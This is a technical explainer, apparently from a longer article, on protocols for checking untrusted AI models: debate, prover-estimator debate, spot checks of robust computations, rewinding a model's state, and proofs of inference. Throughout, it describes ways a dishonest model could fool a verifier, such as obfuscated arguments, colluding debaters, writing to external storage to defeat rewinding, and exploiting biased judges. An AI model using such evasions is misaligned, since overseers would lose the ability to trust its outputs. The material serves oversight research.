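The proof depends on an example in which one wrong answer changes the output and the answers follow no pattern. It doesn't apply to computations that tolerate some wrong answers (see "Checking a single untrusted model by sampling and rewinding"). It also doesn't apply to oracles that are easy to predict, since, as Barbara and colleagues note in slides on the result, the parties can learn such an oracle and then use an ordinary proof. Where the boundary lies is an open problem. The theorem rules out a protocol that would work for every computation and every oracle, but it doesn't establish that every contract review must be expensive, since a lawyer who has accepted a standard clause in a hundred contracts will probably accept it in the next.

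*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another workaround, in which whoever answers for the oracle signs each answer digitally. The prover can then show that it holds valid signatures on answers that make M output 1, because checking a signature is an ordinary calculation. The verifier no longer has to question the lawyer, but the lawyer still has to answer all of M's questions once. Signing is therefore better suited to a review that many people will rely on than to one that produces a single training example.

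### Two provers and a judge

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), adds a second prover. Alice makes a claim, Bob disputes it, and a judge with limited time decides between them.

Suppose O answers eight questions with yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes. There are five yeses, but Alice claims six. In each round, Alice states the running count halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob picks the half he says contains the mistake.

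| Round | Questions in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 3 after question 4 | 3 | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 5 after question 6 | 4 | 5 to 6 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 4 after question 5 | 3 | 5 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that question 5 raised the count from 3 to 4. The judge asks only question 5, gets the answer "no", and rules against her.

Bob's method never fails because the disputed stretch always begins with a true count and ends with a false one. If Alice's count in the middle is true, the second half has this property, and if it is false, the first half does. If Alice had given the true count of 3 after question 5, Bob would have picked question 6, where her count jumps from 3 to 5, and the judge could have rejected that jump without asking anyone. If Alice's original claim is true and Bob is the liar, every step he can lead the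 judge to is correct, so Alice wins.

For a general program, Alice states the machine's entire memory contents at the halfway point. Narrowing a million-step computation to a single step takes about 20 halvings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Checking whether a thousand answers contain an even number of yeses takes one question with two provers, compared with at least 667 with one.

### What the debate theorems guarantee

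The 2018 theorem shows that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. Its proof starts from the same formulas as Shamir's, built with "for every" and "there is". Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables, Bob chooses values for the "for every" variables, and the judge evaluates the resulting formula. By then every variable is 0 or 1, so the judge can send any query in the formula directly to O. The proof therefore relativizes, unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE, which uses polynomials. But the theorem assumes that both provers play perfectly, and with 50 variables that may require searching 2⁵⁰ cases.

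Doubly-efficient debate removes that assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover to do only about as much work as the computation itself takes, while its dishonest opponent may have unlimited computing power. In the table, which omits constant factors, T is the number of steps, S the memory, l the length of a question to the oracle, and K a measure of sensitivity.

| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
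|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Unlimited | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination with variable answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the cross-examination protocol, Alice writes out a full record of the computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step. The debaters and the judge may also question separate copies of each debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate, so a liar can't adjust its story to the questions.

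The last row covers cases where people disagree with each other or with themselves. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might predict that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters and compares the result with her prediction. To continue the computation, the debaters need an answer drawn at random with the probability Alice stated. Each names a number between 0 and 1, and they draw the answer using the fractional part of the sum, which neither can control.

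The sensitivity K limits how much the final probability can change when the probabilities of individual answers change. The theorem saves human effort only if K is well below √T. For the parity of N answers that are nearly certain, K is about N, so once people's answers vary, the theorem doesn't help with the example that defeated a single prover. The same is true of a contract in which every clause must be right. Even in the favourable case of K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge draw a constant but large number of samples, about 20 million, to settle one objection. The proof relies on that many samples, but a real debate might need far fewer.

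### Honesty, ability and privacy

Soundness is a weaker guarantee with two provers than with one. It ensures that a false claim fails whatever strategy Alice uses, provided that Bob follows his honest strategy. If both provers lie together, the theorem gives no guarantee. Once training is over, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors envisage running the debate with no human judge and trusting Alice's output on the sole condition that Bob raises no objection.

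Chen and colleagues criticise debate for assuming that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. The second criticism is stronger. Training rewards Bob for exposing Alice, but this produces honesty only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged. Doubly-efficient debate relaxes the assumption of equal ability by allowing the liar far more computing power. However, the honest prover still has to carry out the whole computation and predict human answers accurately, which may be more than it can do.

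Debate is also poorly suited to confidential data. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız consider an employer who wants to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records. If both provers receive the records, the dishonest one can pass them on. If only the honest prover receives them, no debate protocol can in general prevent the verifier or the opponent from recovering them or finding other data that would pass the same check.

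### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the halving protocol, Bob always knows which half to choose because he can compute the true count himself. He can do this only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full, in steps that a person can judge. A model may have learnt shortcuts that reach the answer in a thousand steps, each of which would take a thousand further steps to justify to a human. The full argument then has a million steps. A recursive debate would expand only the step that Bob disputes, so Alice would write about 2,000 steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* finds that this scheme fails if Alice can make a thousand claims of which one is false and neither debater knows which.

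For example, let x be the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that x is composite, but no known method finds its factors in reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She argues that x has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which. Bob picks a half, Alice splits it again, and after about a thousand rounds they reach a single number. Bob's chance of having guessed his way to a factor is about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so when the judge divides x by the number, he almost certainly finds a remainder and rules for Alice.

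Barnes and Christiano describe a similar example in *Debate update*, but doubt that it would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a flaw in the proof of a primality test would be easy to find, whereas a hidden factor wouldn't be.

Experiments with human debaters and judges worried the researchers more. The debaters argued over physics questions, such as ones about floating icebergs or a ball on a string. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and the only way to find the flaw was to go through every step. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has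 enough false assumptions to prove anything.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and can also fail if a single step is wrong. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer from experience, yet have no argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power.

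### Making Bob estimate instead of search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. One round goes as follows.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states how probable each subclaim is, given the answers to the earlier ones.
3. The scoring compares the probability that these estimates imply for the current claim with the one Bob gave it before. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other.
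4. Alice picks a subclaim that she says Bob has got wrong, and it becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. If Bob's estimate was off in the direction Alice named, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. The stakes grow each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob in a late round than she lost in all the earlier ones. She also receives a small reward at the start if a yes-or-no answer drawn from Bob's first estimate matches hers.

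Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of x into ten ranges, and neither debater has any idea which range contains the factor. Bob says that each range is empty with probability 90%. If Alice bets that a range is more likely to be empty than he says, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she bets the other way. Bob can make each estimate depend on the earlier answers, so he can also express that exactly one range is not empty, which is consistent with his view that x is composite.

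Alice can still win by being honest. Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 10%. If his estimates for the subclaims imply a much higher probability, Alice earns a reward for the inconsistency. Otherwise, his estimate for at least one true subclaim is also far too low, and she pursues that subclaim through its own subclaims until Bob contradicts himself or the human judge contradicts him. Telling the truth therefore guarantees Alice some reward, while Bob can keep her reward close to zero if she lies.

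For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed Alice, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth on average, and who needs only a limited number of calls to her strategy. They construct him by gradient descent, correcting his estimates wherever she can beat them. They note that nobody can run this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. Training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

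His computation grows moderately with the length of the question, but it includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. If the argument's length is the square of the question's, subclaim estimates may be off by up to 25 percentage points, and the hidden constant is 1, the theorem's formula gives q = 2,048. The factor is then 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, so the theorem gives a reason to try this kind of debate but no estimate of how much computation a real one would take.

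### Stable arguments

The guarantee for true claims requires a condition called stability. In the main theorem, this means that if the estimate for each subclaim changes by less than some margin τ, the probability of the claim those subclaims support must change by less than τ/2.

An argument with ten steps that must all be right is unstable. If all ten are true and Bob gives each a 93.3% chance, he is off by less than 7 points on each step, but his estimates multiply to only a 50% chance that the conclusion is true. He can therefore deny a true claim with little penalty. A conclusion that needs only a majority of nine independent pieces of evidence to be right is stable, because it still has a 99.9% chance of being true if Bob gives each piece 90%.

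A contract with 1,000 essential clauses is unstable as it stands, but independent checks can help. If each clause gets nine checks, each 90% reliable, and the majority decides, the chance that all 1,000 verdicts are right is 41%. With 25 checks per clause, it is 99.98%. The theorem on stable arguments uses the same voting method, which goes back to von Neumann.

Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety, because Bob can stop a lying Alice from winning even when her argument is unstable. The voting method is an exception, because the majority can be wrong if the 25 checks share a blind spot. The protocol cannot detect that the checks aren't independent, so someone has to establish their independence separately.

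### Objections and replies

The main objections to the protocol are in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of it. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including every proof whose steps must all be correct. It had always been possible to reject everything that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano had wanted to tell honest arguments of this kind apart from obfuscated ones.

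Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and hoped for more experiments with human participants. Pfau, who had thought the result a significant advance, asked whether she was concerned that the Bob whose existence the paper proves is too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes has the stronger argument. The protocol improves on blanket rejection because it rewards stable arguments without anyone having to sort them first, but her original examples remain unsolved.

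Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob might also see Alice's reasoning. He conceded that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The debaters must therefore be fully comparable in ability again, a requirement that doubly-efficient debate had relaxed.

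Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, for example people who rate any gloomy-sounding claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit the bias. If Bob predicts the biased verdicts, his estimates become inconsistent with each other, and if he sticks to the truth, he loses when the human judges the last claim. Irving called this a big issue. He explained that debate speeds up a very long process of human judgement, so if biased answers would make the full process reach a wrong answer, a debate that imitates it perfectly will reach the same one.

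## Checking a single untrusted model by sampling and rewinding

Debate reduces the verifier's questions to a handful, but only if one of the two models is honest. With a single model, no protocol can reduce the number of questions for every computation that consults a human judge. For example, none can do so when the computation is to determine whether the number of yes answers is even. Fewer questions are enough for some computations, including those whose result stays the same when a limited number of answers are wrong. To change such a result, a dishonest model has to falsify so many answers that a few random checks will almost certainly find a false one.

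### How robustness makes spot checks work

Suppose a program asks an outside oracle O, such as a panel of reviewers, N yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues call the program ρ-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most ρN of the answers are wrong. For example, the program might ask 1,000 reviewers whether a summary is accurate and output 1 if more than half say yes. If 700 say yes, the output stays 1 if any 199 answers change but can become 0 if 200 change, so the program is 0.199-robust on this summary.

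A prover that claims an output of 0 needs a list of answers that leads to 0, so at least 200 of the 1,000 answers must be false. If the verifier picks 40 entries at random and asks those reviewers itself, it misses every false answer with probability at most 0.8⁴⁰, about 1 in 7,500. As with spot checks of a proof string, t random checks all miss with probability at most (1 − ρ)ᵗ, so a soundness error of ε takes about ln(1/ε)/ρ checks. Reaching ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ takes roughly 28/ρ checks, whether the program asks a thousand questions or a billion. In the even-or-odd count, ρ is below 1/N, so the formula gives more checks than there are questions.

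Some programs choose later questions based on earlier answers, so one wrong answer can change the next question. The definition allows for this by comparing each answer with O's answer to the question the program actually reached.

### Proofs of proximity

Comparing a few listed answers with O isn't enough. When the verifier asks for entry 412, a dishonest prover could send a different question to which O gives a convenient answer. It could also claim an output that doesn't follow from its list.

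Chen and colleagues close these gaps with a proof of proximity, in protocols they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A proof of proximity is an interactive proof about a string too long for the verifier to read in full. The verifier reads a few positions and rejects, with high probability, any string that differs from every valid string in at least a chosen fraction of its positions, but it may accept a string with fewer errors.

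Let Q be the list of the program's questions with O's true answers, and call a list valid if it leads the program to output 1. If the program's true output is 0, robustness implies that every valid list differs from Q in more than ρN entries. A verifier that could look up entries in Q would therefore reject the claim, but only the prover has computed Q. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol solves this problem as follows.

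1. The two parties run the proof of proximity for Q. At the end, the verifier knows which positions it needs to see.
2. The prover sends the question and the answer at each of those positions.
3. The verifier puts each of these questions to O and compares the answers.
4. The prover shows, with the layer-by-layer protocol for circuits, that the program really asks these questions on this input.

If the checks in steps 3 and 4 pass, the prover has almost certainly sent the true entries of Q, and the proof of proximity rejects a false claim when run on those entries. The prover doesn't have to commit to anything, because the input and O already determine Q.

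The verifier asks O only about 1/ρ questions, but its running time also includes a term of about ρN times the circuit's depth. With N at a million questions and ρ = 0.3, ρN alone is 300,000. The verifier can reduce this term by treating the program as less robust than it is. Setting ρ = 0.001 lowers ρN to 1,000, but the verifier must then ask O roughly a thousand questions instead of a few.

### When a question depends on earlier answers

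Suppose reviewers first label every clause of a contract, and the program then sends the disputed clauses to a senior lawyer. Step 4 no longer works for the questions sent to the lawyer, because those questions depend on the reviewers' answers, and the layer-by-layer protocol can't handle a calculation that consults O.

Running another proof of proximity to show that the lawyer's questions follow from the reviewers' answers doesn't solve this problem. A single question to the lawyer may depend on a single reviewer, so this part of the program may not be robust even if the whole program is. The proof shows only that some list of answers close to the true one produces the questions the prover sent. There may be many such lists, and a dishonest prover can pick whichever suits it after learning which positions the verifier asks for.

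Chen and colleagues repair this with checksums. Before anything else, the prover sends a short summary of each level's list, so constructed that two different lists near the true one never share a summary. If a prover may change at most one entry, two sums are enough. One adds up the entries, and the other adds up each entry multiplied by its position, both modulo a prime larger than the list's length. Two lists that are each one change from the truth differ from one another in at most two positions, i and j, by amounts a and b. If their checksums match, then

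a + b = 0 and ia + jb = 0 (modulo the prime).

Together these give a(i − j) = 0, so a and b are zero and the lists are identical. To allow for r changes, the prover sends 2r such sums, weighted by successive powers of the position. The paper's checksums come from Reed–Solomon codes, which work on this principle.

Each proof of proximity now also shows that the list matches its checksum, so the prover can answer from at most one list. Unlike a hash, the checksum needs no assumption about collisions. It gives no guarantee about lists that are far from the true one, but the proof of proximity rules those out.

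The drawbacks are that the checksums grow with ρN and that errors on different levels add up. With d levels, the total number of wrong answers must stay within ρN, so each level's allowance is ρ/d and the verifier needs about d times as many questions.

### Cheaper arguments with commitments

A hash tree makes the protocol much simpler. The prover runs the whole program, builds a tree over its list of questions and answers, and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's argument to show that the committed list follows the program's rules and leads to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ρ random entries and checks them with O. If more than ρN answers are false, the sample contains none of them with probability at most e⁻², about 14%, and more samples reduce that. The levels cause no problems because the root fixes all of them at once, but soundness now holds only against computationally bounded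 provers.

Chen and colleagues also cover programs that aren't robust, provided that O itself is a polynomial of low degree and will answer at any point of a field. Take O(z) = z² + 1 modulo 97 and a program that asks about 3 and 5, where the true answers are 10 and 26. The prover packs the questions into G(z) = 2z + 1, which is 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. It packs the answers into

F(z) = O(G(z)) = 4z² + 4z + 2.

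The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. To pass off 27 as the second answer, a cheating prover could commit to 4z² + 5z + 1 instead of F, which gives the answers 10 and 27. If the verifier draws 10 as its random point, G gives 21 and O(21) is 54, but the false polynomial gives 63. The two polynomials agree only at z = 1, so one question to O exposes the lie with probability 96/97, and almost always does so in a large field.

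This doesn't help with human judges, who can't answer a query at a random field point. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since any table extends to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point depends on nearly every entry, so someone the verifier trusts must process the whole database to answer a single query. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

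### Restoring the model before each question

A verifier that runs the model on its own machine can save the model's state and restore it later, which erases the model's memory of anything in between. Guan and colleagues use this to avoid hash trees, levels and checksums. Their protocol begins as an interactive oracle proof (IOP), in which the verifier reads only a few positions of the prover's long messages.

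1. The prover runs the program and records every question, every answer from O and the value of every gate. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which fixes a string.
2. Treating the recorded answers as ordinary inputs, the prover shows by an IOP that the string is close to the encoding of a run that follows the program's rules and ends in the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ρ of the program's questions at random. With the prover's help, it decodes each of them and its recorded answer from the string.
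4. It puts these questions to O and accepts only if every answer matches.

The soundness error of one run is at most 1/3, of which the sampling accounts for half. Twenty-six runs bring it below 2⁻⁴⁰.

To read a position in the string, the verifier restores the model to the moment just after it fixed the string and asks for that position alone. It restores the same state before each further query, and the model never sends the whole string. Each reply can depend only on the restored state and the position requested, so the replies to all possible positions form a single string that was fixed before the first query. A cheating model can therefore do no better than a cheating prover in the original IOP, however much computing power it has. The soundness is statistical, with the same error as the IOP, and requires no assumption about hash functions.

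In the earlier FRI example, a prover that had never written a first string could calculate a passing second answer from its first answer. A restored model no longer has that first answer or the random number needed for the calculation.

Two provers in separate rooms can also replace a fixed string, but less efficiently, because the second prover checks only one of the first prover's answers. Rewinding fixes all of them, so in the earlier example with ten positions per test, 20 rounds with rewinding give the same assurance as 270 with two provers. Guan and colleagues also prove that any protocol with several provers works with one rewindable model, which plays each prover in turn with no memory of the others' conversations.

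### What the snapshot has to contain

Soundness fails if the model can use storage that the verifier doesn't restore, as Guan and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the model can write to a file on another machine. After each question it records the position and its reply, and after the next restore it reads the record and adapts. The verifier can't detect this cheating from the replies, because they look like an honest model's. An editable database or a second model that it can message would also work, and a model with internet access can reach many of both.

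The snapshot must also include the source of the model's random choices. Otherwise the model could answer the same question differently after different restores, and its answers would not all come from a single string.

All this requires the verifier to control the machine, for instance through trusted hardware or a virtual machine that it can save and reload. A customer who sends questions to a company's server lacks this control and would have to trust the company's claim that it restored the model.

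### What each protocol costs

In the table, n is the length of the input, N is the number of questions in the program, D is the circuit's depth, and d is the number of levels. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors and the extra work needed for a smaller error.

| Protocol | Soundness | Questions to O | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity, questions known in advance | Statistical | 1/ρ | ρND + 1/ρ + n | D |
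| Proofs of proximity with checksums | Statistical | d/ρ | d(ρND + 1/ρ + n) | dD |
| Hash tree | Computational | 1/ρ | 1/ρ + n | 1 |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | n | 1 |
| Rewinding | Statistical | 1/ρ | 1/ρ + n | 1 |

In the rewinding protocol, n includes the length of the output. The verifier must first read the circuit once, which takes about as long as running it, but it can reuse that work for every later input. The honest prover's running time is proportional to the size of the circuit, whereas Chen and colleagues guarantee only that their honest prover runs in polynomial time.

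On these figures, rewinding gives the verifier the low overhead of the hash tree without its cryptographic assumption, but it requires control of the prover's machine.

### The MNIST experiment

Guan and colleagues tried the rewinding protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their classifier is the judge from the 2018 debate experiment, which receives only six non-zero pixels of an image. They call each choice of six pixels a view, and on random views the classifier predicts the right digit 59.4% of the time. The oracle receives a view and a candidate digit and returns whether the classifier predicts that digit. The program queries the oracle with that digit and N random views of one image, and outputs 1 if more than half of the answers are yes.

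They used 50 images and raised N from 2⁸ to 2²⁶, about 67 million. (A few images have too few distinct views for the largest sizes and drop out there.) At every size, the median ρ was between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier took the smallest number of samples t for which

(1 − ρ)ᵗ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹,

which leaves room for the IOP's own error within a total of 2⁻⁴⁰. Solving for t gives 41 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.312 that is 76 after rounding up, for 0.30 it is 80, and for 0.32 it is 74. The medians in the experiment cover the same range.

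| Questions in the program | Verifier's questions | Running the program directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 2²² | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 230 ms |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 910 ms |

Verification becomes faster than running the program at about seven million questions. At the largest size, verification takes an eighth as long as running the program, while the prover takes about 60 times as long.

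The number of questions matters more than these times, because the classifier's answers came from table lookups that each took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person needed one minute for each answer, the verifier's 80 questions would take 80 minutes and the program's 67 million would take almost 128 years.

The experiment measured only running time. Every prover was honest, so the error of 2⁻⁴⁰ comes from the proof and was not tested against cheating provers. The provers were also ordinary programs, and the timings leave out saving and restoring their state. With a real model, each restore would take additional time because the state has to be copied.

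### The comparison with Flock

The second experiment measures what a prover saves by not hashing. Flock, a proof system by Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, proves many evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3 at once, which is an ordinary calculation with no outside oracle. Flock uses hash trees and questions derived by hashing to turn an IOP into a single message. Guan and colleagues took the same IOP, removed this hashing and rewound the prover before each query.

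The rewound prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the hashing prover at every size. On the largest instance, with 2³⁴ bits of data, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. Part of the gain comes from not building hash trees. Another part comes from completing only the rows of a string that the verifier requests, whereas a prover that hashes a string must compute all of it.

The rest of the speed-up comes from a lower security target. Flock is designed for the 128 bits of security usual for hashed proofs, whereas Guan and colleagues accepted an error of about 2⁻⁴², which is enough with a live verifier, and used a smaller field. The two systems also provide different guarantees, since the rewound prover convinces only the party that did the rewinding. The reported speed-up combines all three savings, so it doesn't show how much rewinding alone contributes.

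### Which tasks are robust

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their MNIST task didn't need a prover. A verifier can estimate a majority by polling some views itself. With ρ = 0.31, about 81% of the views point to the right digit, and a poll of 115 views would get the majority wrong with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. The protocol uses about 40 fewer questions than this poll.

They also chose the images for robustness, taking the first 50 for which the smallest program accepted the right digit with ρ of at least 1/8. An image on which the classifier did no better than its average of 59.4% would have ρ of about 0.09 and need nearly 300 samples. Calculating ρ required the answers to all N questions, which a verifier in real use wouldn't have. If the verifier assumed ρ was 0.31, a false claim could pass all 76 checks 2% of the time when ρ was actually 0.05, and 47% of the time when it was 0.01.

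A prover is useful when the program computes something from the answers that can't be computed from a small sample. For instance, a program might train a spam filter on a million human labels and report whether the filter blocks a certain message. 76 labels are too few to train that filter, but a verifier can check 76 of the million and leave the training to the prover. This check is meaningful only if someone shows that no choice of, say, 300,000 false labels would change the filter's verdict, which is very unlikely to be true. A tolerance of 1% false labels is more plausible, but the verifier then needs to check about 2,800 labels for an error probability of 2⁻⁴¹.

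Programs that decide in stages also lose robustness. Suppose a program makes 20 decisions in a row, each by polling 1,000 people, of whom 81% favour the right choice. A lying prover can change just 310 answers in the last poll, about 1.5% of all 20,000 answers. Catching this with an error probability of 2⁻⁴¹ takes about 1,800 questions. A verifier that polled 115 people at each stage would ask 2,300 questions and need no prover.

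Chen and colleagues argue for robustness in general because people make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few of their answers did means little anyway. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority.

Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers where they matter. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, one of them bad, and 25 reviewers are asked about each clause. If all 25 reject the bad clause, the prover can get the contract accepted by falsifying 13 of the 25,000 answers, or about 0.05%. With one reviewer per clause, it would have to falsify one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%. Adding reviewers therefore roughly halves the share of answers the prover must falsify. Reducing the verifier's error to 1/6 now takes about 3,400 questions, while asking once about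 every clause would take only 1,000.

Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with the same contract, and they say that every passage of it must be correct. The leading example in the later paper has the same difficulty. A model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke, and a single memo may be enough to establish a violation. Robustness fits questions about what is generally true of a large body of material, but not a search for one fatal flaw, which is often the purpose of a safety check.

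A verifier accepts an honest prover whether or not the program is robust, so acceptance is not evidence of robustness. If the verifier accepts the contract after 76 successful checks, it can be confident that few clauses are bad, because a contract with 4% bad clauses would pass all 76 less than 5% of the time. But a contract with only one bad clause would pass 92% of the time.

Human answers also create a problem for honest provers, because the protocol rejects after one mismatch. A model that predicts people's answers with 99% accuracy would match all 76 only 47% of the time. Robustness helps because the output is still right if 1% of the answers are wrong, so a verifier could take 160 samples and allow up to ten mismatches. With ρ = 0.31, a false claim would still pass with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, and the honest model would fail about once in a million attempts.

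Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether the idea of redundancy can be made into a theorem. Their model also assumes that the verifier has the full program but lacks the resources to run it. There is no program to check for tasks that nobody knows how to break down into questions, such as judging a research plan that no person fully understands. They list this case as an open problem too.

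## Proofs attached to AI outputs

Suppose a customer asks a company's AI model for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and the model answers 6. A proof attached to the answer could show that a particular model produced it, that 6 is the greatest common divisor, or that the model answers nearly all such questions correctly. None of these claims implies the others. A model that is right 99% of the time can be wrong this time, and if it had answered 12, the company could still have proved that the model produced that answer.

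### Which model produced the answer

A customer of a hosted model receives only text. The company may have switched to a smaller model when its servers were busy, or rounded the weights (the numbers the model learnt in training) more coarsely than it advertised. A proof of inference is meant to rule this out. The company publishes a commitment to the weights W. For each prompt x and random seed r, it proves that its output equals F(W, x, r), where F is the model's calculation.

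Unlike a contract review, this calculation can be done without consulting anyone, so the protocols for ordinary circuits apply. Most of it is matrix multiplication, which sum-check handles well, but two other parts are harder to handle.

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after every step, so the order of the steps matters. If each step rounds to a whole number, 0.4 + 0.4 + 10 gives 11, but 10 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 10. A server's order of addition can change with the number of requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change one word of the output and then every word after it. A proof needs a function with exactly one right output, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding in advance.

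To check a rounding, the prover supplies the remainder. Dividing 20 by 16 and rounding down gives 1 with remainder 4, and the verifier checks that 16 × 1 + 4 = 20. It must also check that the remainder is below 16, or the prover could claim a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 20. In arithmetic modulo 97, the prover could also claim a quotient of 7 and a remainder of 5, because 16 × 7 + 5 = 117, which equals 20 modulo 97. The verifier prevents this by requiring the quotient to be at most 5, which keeps the total below 97. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion to keep the arithmetic fast, so it needs limits like this throughout the model.

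### Looking up what polynomials cannot express

The other trouble comes from functions such as the exponential, which models use to turn scores into probabilities. No low-degree polynomial matches them. Many systems put inputs and their rounded outputs in a table and prove that every input-output pair in the calculation appears there. Random weights combine each pair into one number.

Suppose the combined table entries are 3, 8 and 20, and the calculation looks up 8, 3 and 8. The prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier draws a random Z to check that

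1/(Z − 8) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 8) = 1/(Z − 3) + 2/(Z − 8).

If one lookup were 9 instead, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 9), which nothing on the right could cancel, and the equation would fail for almost every Z. (The prover shows that the long sums are right with the layer-by-layer protocol.)

Modulo 97, though, a prover could use the false value 97 times, and the 97 copies of 1/(Z − 9) would add up to zero. This is a practical risk for Sable, which makes about 720 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than its prime. Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts, so no false value can appear often enough in a group for its terms to add up to zero.

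### What a proof of inference costs

*zkLLM* (2024) was an early demonstration of proofs for language models with billions of parameters. The table compares it with two systems from 2026. The zkLLM figures are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic built, are from Solberg, whose own system competes with it.

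| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 362 MB | No |

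FlashProve's model is the largest, but it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks just one token, the model's most likely next token after the prompt. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, the random choice of each token, and the rule for when to stop.

*Jolt Atlas* (2026), which describes another lookup-based system, puts the overhead of general-purpose proofs at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original calculation. Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, or about 90 times as long as a fast engine running an ordinary 8-bit version. The proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at a GPU price of $2.50 an hour, and one CPU core checks it in 19 seconds. An auditor could afford this for selected answers, but it would add a lot to the cost of every chat message. The survey *Crypto x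 AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a few hundred positions of the encoded weights, and any half of the full encoding determines the rest. After about 19,000 proofs, an observer could calculate the whole model. This is harmless if the weights are already public, but a company that wants to keep them secret needs a zero-knowledge proof. For sum-check, the prover can commit in advance to a random polynomial h and state its sum. The verifier then picks a random number c, and the two run the protocol on g + c·h instead of g. The random values of h mask those of g in every message.

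### The model in the proof and the model in use

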